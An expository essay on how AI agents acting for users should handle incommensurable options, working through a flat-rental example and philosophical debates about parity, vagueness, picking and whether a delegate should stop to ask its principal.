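# Incomplete preferences and incommensurable options in decisions delegated to AI

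## The problem of acting for someone whose values do not rank the options

Two options are incommensurable for a person when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The philosopher Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, suggests everyday examples, such as whether to live in the country or the city and whether to become a physician or an architect. AI agents, software systems that act for a user rather than only advise, now make some choices for people. The principal is the person for whom a choice is made, and the delegate is whoever makes it, here usually an AI agent. The question is what the delegate should do when the principal's values do not rank two options, as will sometimes happen.

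Suppose an agent has to rent a flat for its principal, who cares about location and space. Out of ten, flat A scores 8 for location and 4 for space, or (8, 4) for short. Flat B scores (4, 8). To compare them overall, the agent needs to know how much location counts against space. Call the weight on location w, so that space gets 1 − w. Then:

- A is worth 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w
- B is worth 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w

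Flat A scores higher than flat B exactly when w, the weight on location, is above 0.5. The principal accepts any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 and regards no single one as correct. At 0.4 flat B wins by 6.4 to 5.6, and at 0.6 flat A wins by the same margin.

There is also a slightly better version of A. Call it A+: the same flat at 20 euros less rent a month, which adds 0.2 to both scores and makes it (8.2, 4.2). (Rent would more naturally be a third objective. Folding it into the other two keeps the arithmetic simple, because 0.2 on both scores is worth 0.2 overall whatever the weight.)

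### Preference, indifference and completeness

Decision theorists use a few basic terms to describe which preferences this principal has and lacks. *Preferences*, a survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts with weak preference and derives the other notions from it. Weak preference is written A ≽ B and means that A is at least as good as B in the view of the person concerned.

- **Preference** (A ≻ B): A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not.
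- **Indifference** (A ∼ B): A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold.
- **Transitivity**: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- **Completeness**: for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. In other words, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.

A person's preferences are incomplete when, for some pairs of options, she neither prefers one option to the other nor is indifferent between them. Many everyday preferences are harmlessly incomplete. Someone who has to choose one of five objects and knows which she likes best does not need to rank the other four.

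The gap is less harmless in the renter's case because it falls between the two flats on offer. A natural model is that she weakly prefers one flat to another when it scores at least as high at every weight she accepts. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) adopts a similar idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who call two options incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. On this model, the renter prefers A+ to A because A+ scores 0.2 higher at every weight. She has no preference between A and B, but she is not indifferent either, because their totals are equal only at a weight of 0.5.

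Her preferences are still transitive. If one flat scores at least as high as a second at every weight, and the second at least as high as a third, then the first scores at least as high as the third at every weight. So a person's preferences can be incomplete without being cyclic.

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, found that philosophers use "incommensurability" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Some mean only that two things lack a common unit of measurement, even though one may be clearly better. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in their revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, use the definition given at the start, that neither option is better and they are not equally good. They keep "incomparable" for the stricter claim that no comparative relation holds between the options. If, as Chang believes, there is a fourth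 relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls parity, then options on a par are incommensurable in Andersson and Hsieh's sense but still comparable.

### The small-improvement test

An agent that knows only that its principal prefers neither of two flats cannot tell incommensurability from indifference. The usual way to distinguish them is the small-improvement test. R. Duncan Luce presented a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. In the best-known example, Joseph Raz describes a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Raz thought that neither career was better, and that slightly improving the legal career would not make it better than the musical one.

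The procedure has three steps.

1. Take two options, neither of which the principal prefers to the other: A and B.
2. Improve one of them slightly, so that she clearly prefers the new version to the old: A+ ≻ A.
3. Find out whether she prefers the improved version to the other option: is it the case that A+ ≻ B?

If she were indifferent between A and B, transitivity would imply that she prefers A+ to B, because she prefers A+ to A. So if she does not prefer A+ to B, she is not indifferent between A and B.

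A+ is worth 4.2 + 4w, which exceeds B's 8 − 4w when w is above 0.475. The 20-euro discount lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.475, but the principal also accepts weights between 0.4 and 0.475, and at those B is still worth more. Since the small improvement does not settle the choice, A and B were not equally good. By contrast, a principal whose weight is exactly 0.5 values A and B at 6 each and A+ at 6.2, so she chooses A+.

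A large enough improvement to A does settle the choice. Adding an amount d to both of A's scores puts it ahead of B when w is above 0.5 − d/8. With d = 1.0, w only has to exceed 0.375, which is below every weight the principal accepts, so she prefers a flat that scores (9, 5) to B. Any d above 0.8 is enough, which at the same exchange rate means taking more than 80 euros off A's rent. Her values therefore rank a great many flats and leave them unranked only within a limited range of scores.

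Because of this band, a "yes" at step 3 may only mean that the improvement was too big, although a "no" does rule out indifference. For example, a principal who accepts only weights from 0.48 to 0.52 has no preference between A and B and is not indifferent, just like the first principal, but 20 euros are enough to make her prefer A+ to B. Someone running the test with that discount would wrongly conclude that she had been indifferent.

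### Options, not objectives

Wang treats incommensurability as a relation among options, such as the flats, rather than objectives, such as location and space. Wang also notes that objectives that differ in kind do not automatically make options incommensurable. For example, location and space differ in kind in every comparison the agent makes, yet a flat scoring (9, 9) beats both A and B at any weight.

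Neither (9, 5) nor B is better on both counts, so renting either flat means giving something up. Pareto optimisation, a standard technique, discards an option only if some alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. It would keep both flats, even though the principal prefers (9, 5). In Wang's more extreme example, such an algorithm could not rank preventing the Holocaust against eating a piece of cake, because they serve different ends, but nobody finds that choice hard. Pareto optimisation also fails to distinguish incommensurability from equality, since it can keep two bundles of fruit between which a shopper is exactly indifferent. An agent that flags every trade-off as incommensurable would therefore flag far too many choices.

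### Four situations that look alike

Imagine that the principal has seen both listings and has expressed no view. At least four different things could be going on.

| Situation | What is true of the principal | What 20 euros off flat A would change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not know her preference | She has an exact weight, say 0.45, and prefers B. The agent knows only that the weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6. | Nothing. She still prefers B, by 6.2 to 6.0, and the agent still does not know it. |
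| She is indifferent | Her weight is exactly 0.5 and both flats are worth 6 to her. | She now prefers A+ to B. |
| She has no preference | She accepts every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and knowing more about the flats would not narrow the range. | Nothing. She has no preference between A+ and B either. |
| She has not yet thought about it | She has never weighed location against space. | Nobody can say until she thinks about it. |

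An agent can easily confuse its own ignorance with a missing preference, because the same interval of weights, 0.4 to 0.6, describes both. If the agent is ignorant, one weight in the interval is correct and better evidence would narrow the range. If the principal has no preference, the interval fully describes her values, and more evidence would only confirm it. Wang uses this difference to separate incommensurability from what engineers call robust optimisation, where a correct set of weights exists but the designer is unsure what it is.

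The small-improvement test is no help with this confusion if the agent runs it on its own estimates. An agent unsure whether the weight is 0.45 or 0.55 will find that 20 euros do not settle the matter, exactly as it would with a principal who has no preference. The test has to go to the principal's own preferences. Even then it excludes only indifference, because she may be uncertain about her own mind. (Some philosophers go further and suspect that every apparent case of incommensurability is ignorance or vagueness underneath.)

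A principal who has not yet thought about the options could turn out to be any of the other kinds. The Stanford survey of preferences sorts incompleteness by how many ways it could be resolved. Sometimes there is exactly one way, typically because the person already had a complete preference but had not reflected enough to find it. Sometimes there are several, and nothing determines in advance which one she will reach. Sometimes there is none, as when a person may be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda.

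A missing preference also may not be permanent. Wang and Chang agree that people who lack a preference can form one by deliberating, without learning any new facts. A principal who accepts the whole range today may decide next week that she is someone who lives near the centre.

### What delegation adds

People choosing for themselves, like delegates, may have to choose before they have finished ranking the options. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls this "decisional inescapability". The renter would face the same pressure if she were looking for a flat herself, because both flats may go to other tenants while she waits.

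When a decision is delegated, the one who acts is no longer the person whose values are at stake. Chang distinguishes machines that aid a decision from machines that substitute for it. An aid can report that flat A is closer to work and flat B is bigger, and stop there. A substitute has to produce an output, such as a signed lease. Many existing systems do so in a way that hides the possibility that the person's values do not rank the options. In Wang's example, a self-driving car's planning software combines safety, comfort, progress and other objectives into a single weighted sum, with weights that engineers have tuned in test scenarios, and chooses the trajectory with the best total. A flat-hunting agent built the same way would return either a best flat or an exact tie, because giving each option a single total presupposes that preferences are complete.

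Suppose the agent rents A. A person or machine that later reads the record will see that A was chosen over B. Wang points out that a single observed choice has at least three possible explanations: the person preferred A, she picked it arbitrarily, or she found the choice hard and then formed a preference by deliberating. Delegation adds another, that the agent picked A and the principal never formed a view.

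This matters because much AI training infers people's values from their choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how common methods assume that a person's choices approximately maximise a single numerical utility, and infer that utility from the choices. The usual model, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

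In the flats example, if the record contains only the one lease, that model's best-fitting utility puts A above B, which means a weight on location above 0.5. The agent may then favour central flats because of its own earlier pick. If the record contains many such choices, split evenly between A and B, the model infers equal utilities. A+ then has a higher utility than B, so an agent maximising the inferred utility would rent A+ every time, even though the principal does not prefer A+ to B. In both cases the inferred utility leaves out the incompleteness of her preferences, because the model cannot represent it.

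Researchers disagree about whether better data could distinguish incommensurability from indifference. Wang holds that choice behaviour alone cannot clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that observed choices may be able to separate indifference from indecisiveness if a standard consistency condition on choice is relaxed. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, tries to separate them using laboratory data and calls this "a challenging task". In principle, it could work as follows in the case of the flats, where A+ is a slightly better version of A. Someone who sometimes takes A over B and sometimes B over A+, but never A over A+, is not choosing like a person who is indifferent between A and B, unless the pattern is noise. But detecting this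 pattern takes repeated choices over related options, and a person who moves house every few years makes very few of them.

Wang also considers an agent that revises its own objectives until it has a preference, much as people do, but knows of no technology that makes this possible. The agent choosing between the two flats has five remaining responses.

- **Fixed weights:** the agent settles on one weight, say 0.55, and rents the flat with the higher total, here A. (The general name for turning several objectives into one number in this way is scalarisation.)
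- **Arbitrary pick:** the agent tosses a coin or does something equivalent.
- **Default:** the agent follows a rule that someone chose in advance for such cases, for instance to take the flat with the shorter lease.
- **Question:** the agent asks the principal about her priorities and uses the answer to decide.
- **Choice set:** the agent shows her several options in place of a single pick, here both flats, and she chooses.

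## Philosophical arguments on whether options can be incommensurable

The example of the two flats assumed that the principal accepts every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 and that no single weight is correct. A sceptic could object that one flat is better for her and she hasn't noticed, or that "better" is too imprecise for her question to have an answer yet. Philosophers mostly argue about this in terms of which option is better rather than which one somebody prefers. For a renter the two questions are closely related, because the better flat is the one that better serves what she cares about.

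### The small-improvement argument

The small-improvement test becomes an argument about value once its results serve as premises.

1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If two options are equally good, whatever is better than one of them is better than the other.

As in the test, premises 2 to 4 rule out that A and B are equally good, and premise 1 rules out that either is better.

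Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, consider this the most influential argument that incommensurability exists. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, traces it to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who used a version about preferences in 1974. Raz made it a test for incommensurable values in 1986. Chang adds that every premise must concern how the options compare in the same respect, which here is how good each is as a flat for this renter. Otherwise the "improvement" could be something irrelevant, such as a free beach holiday from the landlord, which improves the deal without making A a better flat.

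The dispute is over premises 1 and 3. Anyone who thinks that a ranking exists must reject at least one of them. If B is slightly better, premise 1 is false; if A and B are exactly equal, premise 3 is false; and if A is better, both are false. Those who blame vagueness say instead that neither premise is definitely true. For them, each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is one way of making "better flat for her" precise, and no single weight makes both premises true. Premise 1 is true only at a weight of exactly 0.5, but premise 3 is false there because A+ is better than B. Raz, Chang and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz accept all four premises but disagree about how to interpret the conclusion.

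### Ignorance of a ranking that exists

Chang calls ignorance perhaps the most widely accepted explanation of hard choices. It is appealing because it needs no new relation between options. The considerations in choosing a home are complicated, and people judge them with a margin of error. A renter whose true weight is 0.45 might well fail to see that B is better than both A and A+, and she would then answer exactly like someone for whom no ranking exists.

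Chang replies with cases in which the person seems to have the final say. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to you right now. You find that neither does. You improve the pie by adding whipped cream, and still neither tastes better. If the improvement is too small to notice, you can add more cream and some cinnamon until the pie is definitely better than before. You know how the desserts taste to you, so ignorance cannot be the explanation. For choices where people lack this authority, Chang argues that practical certainty is enough. A person can be sure enough that she switched off the kitchen lights that she doesn't need to go home and check, and she can be similarly sure that neither of two careers is better.

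The dessert case is persuasive, but it assumes that adding cream improves the pie by more than the margin of error for comparing pie with sorbet, which may be much wider than the margin for comparing pie with pie. The reply is also weaker for flats, because a renter has no special authority over how much she will mind a long commute in January. The ignorance view, however, requires an exact fact about every pair of options, such as a precise rent, to the cent, at which A becomes better than B.

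If the ignorance view is right, the delegate should search further and then act on its best estimate of the weight. Epistemicists about vagueness, who hold one version of this view, think that a word like "bald" has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover. If "better flat for her" has such a boundary, more evidence will not reveal it, so the delegate has less reason to search.

### Incomparability

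Raz took his test to show that the options are incomparable in the strict sense. He also argued, independently of the test, that some relationships consist partly in a refusal to trade them for other goods. On this view, a person who would put a price on time with her spouse does not have quite the relationship she thinks she has. Raz concluded that companionship and money are incomparable for anyone in such a relationship. Even if it succeeds, this argument does not extend to a choice between two flats, because no such relationship depends on refusing to compare them.

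Raz's main difficulty is explaining how a choice between incomparable options can be rational. Suppose a pear and a banana are incomparable as desserts and you want the pear. Raz held that the wanting does not count when you compare the fruits but can still make it rational to take the pear. Chang objects that if the wanting is relevant to the choice, it belonged in the comparison from the start and Raz counts it twice, while if it is irrelevant, bringing it in changes the question.

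*Hard Choices* also distinguishes two ways of choosing arbitrarily. Picking is taking either option after comparing them and finding them equal, and plumping is choosing with no comparison to go on. Picking is a rational response, whereas plumping lies outside reason. Yet people treat choices between careers or homes as matters to reason about, which Chang takes as evidence that these options are comparable. Defenders of incomparability reply that a choice is rational as long as no available option is better, and that this is true of either flat. Chang thinks "not better" is a reason only if it results from a comparison. It is not obvious why, since the renter can rule out every worse flat without comparing the two that remain.

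If Raz is right, the delegate may choose freely among the options that no other option beats. If the principal happens to feel like having one of them, the delegate can choose that one.

### Parity and the chaining argument

Chang agrees with Raz that neither option is better and that they are not equally good, but denies that they are incomparable. Chang's earlier thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), argued that no bearers of value are incomparable. The best-known argument for this, the chaining argument, starts from an option that is clearly worse than another and therefore comparable with it. Andersson and Herlitz give the example of a very bad novelist, who is clearly worse than a good poet.

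1. Raise A's rent by 100 euros, which lowers its scores to (7, 3). B now wins at every weight the principal accepts, so the two flats are comparable.
2. Lower the rent again, 20 euros at a time.
3. When two options are very different in kind, a small change on a single dimension cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one.
4. After five steps the flat is A again, so A and B are comparable.

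Since the small-improvement argument has excluded "better", "worse" and "equally good", the flats must stand in a fourth relation, parity.

The relation between A and B does change along the chain. When A costs 80 euros extra, B is better at every accepted weight except 0.6, where they tie. When A costs 60 euros extra, A is better at weights above 0.575. Chang can accept that the relation changes here from "worse" to "on a par", and denies only that comparability disappears. Critics doubt step 3. Luke Elson argues that the chain exploits vagueness in the word "comparable", much as one can "prove" that a single grain is a heap by removing grains one at a time. Chang answers that "comparable" could hardly be vague unless "better", "worse" or one of the other relations were vague too. Henrik Andersson objects that any difference is a sum of small ones, so step 3 assumes what it should prove.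 Chang answers that the principle holds only for certain pairs, and readers have to judge for themselves whether it holds for a given pair. The argument will therefore convince only those who already find step 3 plausible for the pair in question.

Chang explains parity in terms of the size of a difference in value and which option it favours. If one option is better, the difference has a size and favours that option. If the options are equally good, its size is zero. If they are on a par, it has a size but favours neither. For example, sorbet and pie differ a good deal in how they please, although neither pleases more. Parity is also not transitive. Pie with cream is on a par with sorbet, and sorbet is on a par with plain pie, but pie with cream is better than plain pie.

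If Chang is right, the delegate should treat options on a par as a distinct kind of case. A person facing such options can commit to a feature of one, such as living near the centre, and so give herself a new reason to choose it. Or she can drift, taking an option without committing to it. It is hard to see how a delegate could make this commitment for her, and Chang herself proposes that machines stop and ask.

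### Vagueness

In a chapter of a volume edited by Andersson and Herlitz, John Broome argues that incommensurability is just vagueness. Everyone agrees that "better" is vague to some extent, so in some cases it is unclear which option is better. Broome thinks there are no additional cases in which it is definite that neither option is better and that they are not equally good.

Broome's older argument relied on what he called the collapsing principle. If A's rent falls euro by euro, then on the view he attacks it passes through a range in which definitely neither flat is better. The edges of this range are presumably blurred, so at the cheap end there would be rents at which B is definitely not better than A, but it is unclear whether A is better than B. According to the collapsing principle, A is then definitely better, because there is some case for calling A better and none for calling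 B better. This contradicts the assumption that the case was unclear. A range of definite incommensurability therefore cannot have blurred edges, and since the edges surely are blurred, Broome concluded that there is no such range.

Broome now concedes that the principle has exceptions. Elson describes a traveller who prefers large countries to others and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is borderline. For this traveller, Ireland is definitely not better than France, and France may be better than Ireland. By the principle, France is then definitely better, which means France is definitely large. When France is compared with China, the principle also implies that France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction. Broome accepts the counterexample but calls the property it relies on contrived and says he knows of no more natural one.

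In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) challenge the collapsing principle with an example that uses only the ordinary word "heavier". A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is unclear whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The principle implies that the statue is definitely heavier than the original bronze and definitely lighter than that bronze plus the crown. That could be true only if the statue contained only part of the crown, which it does not. So the principle looks less secure than Broome suggests, even as a rule for common cases.

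Broome's current argument is about sequences of choices. His own example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, but the flats can also illustrate it. On Monday the agent can have A+, which is flat A for 20 euros less, or B, and it takes B. On Tuesday the discount has expired, but the agent can still swap B for A, and it does. The principal ends up with A when she could have had A+, even though neither choice alone selected a worse flat.

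If the incommensurability is definite, both choices were permissible, and Broome finds no satisfactory account of what went wrong. If it is vagueness, he can explain what went wrong. At weights above 0.475 the agent should have kept A+ on Monday, and at weights below 0.5 it should have kept B on Tuesday. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions, so the agent made a mistake however one makes "better" precise, though it may be indefinite which choice was the mistake. Broome does not infer that Tuesday's swap was forbidden, because someone may reasonably regard Monday's choice as the error and accept a loss to reverse it.

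Chang gives two answers in another chapter of the same volume. One is that a decree can settle a borderline case of a vague term but not a hard choice. If a man is borderline bald, we can decide to call him bald, and no question remains. If a teacher decrees that Timmy's finger painting is more beautiful than Tommy's very different one, the question of how they compare remains open. Defenders of the vagueness view attribute the sense that it remains open to high stakes, or to the thought that someone else might have decided differently. Chang chose finger paintings because little depends on them. But a reader who does not share the sense that the question remains open has no further reason to accept this answer.

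The other answer is that losing the 20 euros was not a mistake. Chang thinks that hard choices are where people may change the direction of their lives, and that doing so sometimes means losing something. Someone who changes careers and ends up in banking without the bonus she was once offered need not have been irrational at any point.

If Broome is right, the delegate may make the vague standard precise by choosing a weight within the accepted range. If it uses the same weight on Monday and Tuesday, it is guaranteed to avoid the loss.

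### Several permissible orderings

For Rabinowicz, one option is better than another if a person is rationally required to prefer it, and two options are on a par if she may rationally prefer either. Wang's definition of incommensurability, which comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz, uses the same idea. This account fits the renter well, since she must prefer A+ to A but may prefer A to B, B to A, or B to A+. It also makes parity less mysterious by defining it through permitted preferences instead of adding it as a basic relation. Rabinowicz arrives at fifteen relations between options by combining required and permitted attitudes in every possible way.

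Dorr and colleagues object that Rabinowicz's definitions conflict with the ordinary meaning of "better". The version of A that costs 80 euros extra ties with B at a weight of 0.6 and loses to B at every lower weight. The renter is therefore required to prefer B or be indifferent, so by Rabinowicz's definition B is at least as good as this version of A, but this version of A is not at least as good as B. Ordinarily, that would make B better. By Rabinowicz's definition it does not, because the renter may be indifferent and so is not required to prefer B. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this result. A delegate can probably accept it too, because it affects only pairs that tie at the edge of the range.

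Broome raises a different problem about the Monday and Tuesday choices. Rabinowicz can say that they reflect a forbidden cycle of B over A+, A over B, and A+ over A. But if cycles are forbidden only because they lead to losses like this one, the explanation is circular. And if the principal changed her mind on Monday night, she never had the whole cycle at once.

Broome also objects that definite incommensurability does not come in degrees, although A+ should compare somewhat better with B than A does. A range of weights can easily supply these degrees. A beats B on half of the accepted range, from 0.5 to 0.6, and A+ beats B on five eighths of it, from 0.475 to 0.6. This calculation assumes that equal stretches of the range count equally, and Broome allows that extra assumptions could provide the degrees he wants.

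On Rabinowicz's account the delegate may choose freely, provided that its choices at any one time fit a single permissible ordering.

### The case that everything is comparable

Dorr and colleagues argue from language that options are never incommensurable. By their principle, Comparability, if it makes sense to ask how good two things are, then at least one of them is at least as good as the other. The principle applies to every comparative expression, including "more beautiful". Their evidence is that certain inferences sound valid, such as "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better." If the two papers could be incommensurable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. The inference sounds just as valid with a made-up adjective, which suggests that it depends on the logic of comparatives and not on anything special about papers.

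An opponent might reply that people usually say "isn't as good" when they mean "is worse", and hear the inference accordingly. In *In defense of value incomparability*, Risberg and Carlsson (2024) respond to another group of arguments against incomparability, which start from the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the good one is better. Suppose A+ counted as a good flat and A did not. If B is good, it is better than A; if B is not good, A+ is better than B. Either way, B is comparable with one of them. So if B is incomparable with both, no standard for a good flat can ever fall between A and A+, although A+ is better. Risberg and Carlsson maintain that incomparability survives such arguments. In *Consequences of Comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl grant that people who find the implications of their principle unacceptable may count them as evidence against it.

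Even if Comparability is true, it gives little guidance on what to do. It can still be vague which flat is better, since Comparability requires only that one flat be at least as good as the other at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, which is the case. Comparability also allows for the relation "scores at least as high at every weight she accepts", which leaves A and B unranked. Dorr and colleagues exempt such stipulated relations, as when logicians use "at least as strong as" to mean "entails". So a delegate that accepts Comparability still has to find out whether it doesn't know which option is better or whether the standard is vague. It then has to search further in the first case or sharpen the standard in the second.

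### Which differences matter to a delegate

Many of these disagreements, including whether there are three relations between options or fifteen, do not affect which flats an agent should discard. Whatever the explanation, it should discard A if A+ is available, and the version of A that costs 100 euros extra if B is available. Given what it knows, it can defend renting either A+ or B.

Whether there is a ranking to find matters because it determines how long the agent should keep looking. If two more viewings narrow the range to 0.42–0.47, the agent knows that B beats A and can stop. If the range does not change, further viewings will probably waste her time, even if there is a ranking that no one can discover.

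Broome's disagreement with Chang matters when choices are linked, as an agent's often are. Using the same weight until the principal says something new is acceptable on every view above and prevents the 20-euro loss. Chang's defence of such losses applies to a person who changes the direction of her own life, so it does not justify an agent swapping B for A without hearing from its principal.

They also disagree about who may settle the matter. If the principal's standard is merely vague, an agent that adopts 0.55 and rents A has made the standard precise in one of the ways it allows. But if the flats are on a par, adopting 0.55 does not settle how they compare, and only the principal can give herself a new reason to prefer one.

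## Philosophical arguments on what a delegate may do

A renter who cannot rank two flats still has to choose one, and few people would object if she tossed a coin. An agent that tosses the coin for her commits someone else to the result, and philosophers disagree about whether it may do so.

### Picking and choosing

The usual vocabulary comes from *Picking and Choosing*, a 1977 paper by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. As the legal scholar Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when a difference in their preferences determines which option they take. They pick when their preferences are symmetrical and they take one anyway, for no reason. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a bowl of seemingly identical candies, where you may take only one and would rather have one than none.

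These are cases of indifference, but the renter is not indifferent. If someone offered you a slightly bigger candy, you would take it, whereas 20 euros off flat A leaves the renter as undecided as before. So permission to pick among candies doesn't automatically extend to flats. *The Concept of Picking* defines picking more broadly, as falling back on a causal process unrelated to reasons when one's reasons fail to single out an option. The renter can pick too under that definition. The paper also argues that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. Someone who picks flat A has to justify picking, but doesn't have to show that A is better than B.

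This suggests a short argument for letting the agent pick.

1. The principal may settle the choice between A and B by tossing a coin.
2. Whatever she may settle by tossing a coin, she may authorise someone else to settle.
3. So she may authorise the agent to pick.

Step 2 is plausible because someone who asks a friend to toss a coin gives up no more control than someone who tosses it herself. But an agent, unlike a coin, may be biased. *The Concept of Picking* distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch and from holding a formal lottery, and these distinctions matter more when somebody else does the picking. An agent that "just picks" may favour whichever listing came first, or the landlord who pays its operator a commission. To give the principal what she authorised, the agent should use a real random device or a rule she has seen.

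The argument also covers only an agent that has her authorisation. It gives no support to one that picks on its own initiative.

### Chang's case for stopping to ask

Chang rejects step 1 for options on a par, although she accepts arbitrary selection in three other situations. Under uncertainty, you are in effect choosing between two black boxes, so you may flip a coin. Incomparable options are outside the scope of rational choice, so you may select at random. If a vague concept makes it indeterminate what you should do, you may make the concept more precise in one way or another. But when options are on a par, Chang holds that it is never "intrinsically permissible" to flip a coin. In the New Statesman (2021), she distinguishes parity from equality, saying that flipping a coin is acceptable for equally good options but that two careers someone agonises over are "simply different".

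Chang thinks people facing hard choices either commit to an option or drift into one. *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, by Cheng, reports an example from a talk she gave in Oxford in February 2025, in which you choose a partner from Tom, Dick and Harry. Committing to Harry makes him the best person for you to spend your life with. If you only drift into the relationship, he remains on a par with Tom and Dick, although you still chose intentionally to be with him. Chang thinks that what people do in hard choices determines which values they have afterwards.

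Chang applies this argument to machines. A machine may correctly predict that the renter would commit to living near the centre, but the prediction does not commit her, and until she commits she has no more reason to rent A than B. A machine that acts on its prediction therefore serves values she does not yet hold, and Cheng reports Chang's conclusion that human and machine values then become misaligned. Chang therefore writes, in a chapter quoted by Wang, that in hard choices a machine "should halt its processing and await human input".

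If the two flats are on a par, however, neither is a bad flat, and the harm the machine has done is not obvious. An interviewer raised a similar objection in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026). Chang replied with the example of well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor, marry a certain person and move to a certain city. None of these need be a bad choice, but a child who obeyed every time would become the person the parents wanted. The example is persuasive about a long series of choices that somebody else imposes, but less so about one choice that the principal has delegated.

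The word "intrinsically" also limits Chang's prohibition. Chang uses it to mean "on the basis of how the options relate to one another", as opposed to extrinsic considerations such as saving time. Suppose both flats will go to other tenants at six o'clock and the principal is on a plane. The deadline is then a reason to let the agent pick, and the prohibition does not exclude it.

Chang also does not require people to commit. She told Cherwell that they may instead drift into the choice of least resistance, although "that would be a shame". If the renter may drift into a flat, it seems she may also do so by telling her agent to take either one. Chang could answer that drifting is still an intentional choice of a particular option, whereas this renter never chose A in particular. That is a real difference, but it seems too small to make delegating the choice impermissible when drifting is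 allowed. Once the renter lives in A, she can still commit to living near the centre, much as someone who drifted into a relationship with Harry can commit to him after a year. She has lost the chance to do the same for B, which she may or may not mind.

### A limit on machines or on delegates

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) uses Chang's theory to argue that there are choices AI "cannot, and should not, resolve". The argument for "cannot" is that every application of machine learning needs an objective function, which compresses a problem into a single number. Single numbers cannot express parity, so no objective function can represent the values of someone whose options are on a par. Goodman adds that there is no obvious way to tell in advance when a person will face such options. Such options may be common, since even choosing between Italy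 and Ethiopia for a holiday can be hard.

This is a good objection to systems that maximise a single number, which is a very common design. It does not apply to a mathematical system that stores the renter's whole range of weights, 0.4 to 0.6, and reports that the two flats are unranked.

The argument for "should not" depends on commitment. Goodman's main example is fairness in algorithms. If several definitions of fairness are on a par, only people, as moral agents, can commit to one of them, and an AI system can then apply it. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, explain why a machine could not make the commitment itself. People who make a promise, or take a binding decision at a meeting, create new reasons because they have the authority to do so, which philosophers call a normative power. A robot may select one option over another,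 but its selection gives nobody a new reason, because it has no will to exercise and no personal autonomy for others to respect.

But a human delegate could not commit on the renter's behalf either. The parents in Chang's example have wills and normative powers of their own, and they still cannot commit for their child. If the renter asked her sister to find a flat, the sister could pick A but could not make living near the centre matter more to the renter. The limit therefore applies to delegates in general, and people often let sisters, assistants and estate agents pick things for them. Being unable to commit for someone does not make it wrong to pick for her, but it does make it wrong to present the pick as something she has committed to.

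### When asking defeats the purpose

Wang's most practical criticism of Chang's and Goodman's position, among several, concerns speed. Driving may involve many hard choices, and a self-driving car that handed each of them back to the driver would defeat its purpose and could be dangerous. Wang thinks the same is probably true of algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses. An agent looking for a flat signs one lease in several weeks, so asking the principal is little trouble. But the same agent may also book the removal van and select an internet provider, and the principal may have delegated the move to avoid thinking about these things. Wang recommends worrying mainly about agents that choose neither very often nor very fast, and expects hard trade-offs with other agents.

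Wang also argues that some hard choices permit picking. If you cannot decide between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture, Wang finds a coin toss entirely appropriate. A coin toss often seems unfitting for Sartre's student, who is torn between staying with his mother and going to war. According to Wang, Chang would say that tossing a coin is to some degree inappropriate even for the holiday. The Cherwell interview applies Chang's view to a choice between chocolate pudding and strawberry ice cream, where it is difficult to believe because any reasons against leaving dessert to a coin are very weak.

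The choice of a pudding and the choice facing Sartre's student differ in their stakes. Ullmann-Margalit's *Difficult Choices* (2007) describes difficult choices as typically involving both significant consequences and a clash of values. Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* argues instead that whether to delegate a decision depends on the structure of the choice and the values at stake, and that the size of the stakes doesn't settle it. These views can be combined. High stakes do not show that a ranking is missing, since, as Goodman notes, marrying the person you love is a big choice but not necessarily a hard one. Once it is clear that there is no ranking, though, the stakes are a good guide to whether a coin toss is an acceptable way to decide.

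*Incommensurability and Agency* describes house hunters who have narrowed the search to a smaller place close to work, a bigger one further away and a fixer-upper. They prefer all three to everything else on the market, but none of the three is better than the others. Most people keep deliberating, and even someone who has to pick immediately may think the choice over afterwards. This gives an agent renting a flat for someone a reason to ask before it signs a long lease, or to pick the flat that is easiest to leave. It does not prove that picking was a mistake, since people worry about any expensive decision.

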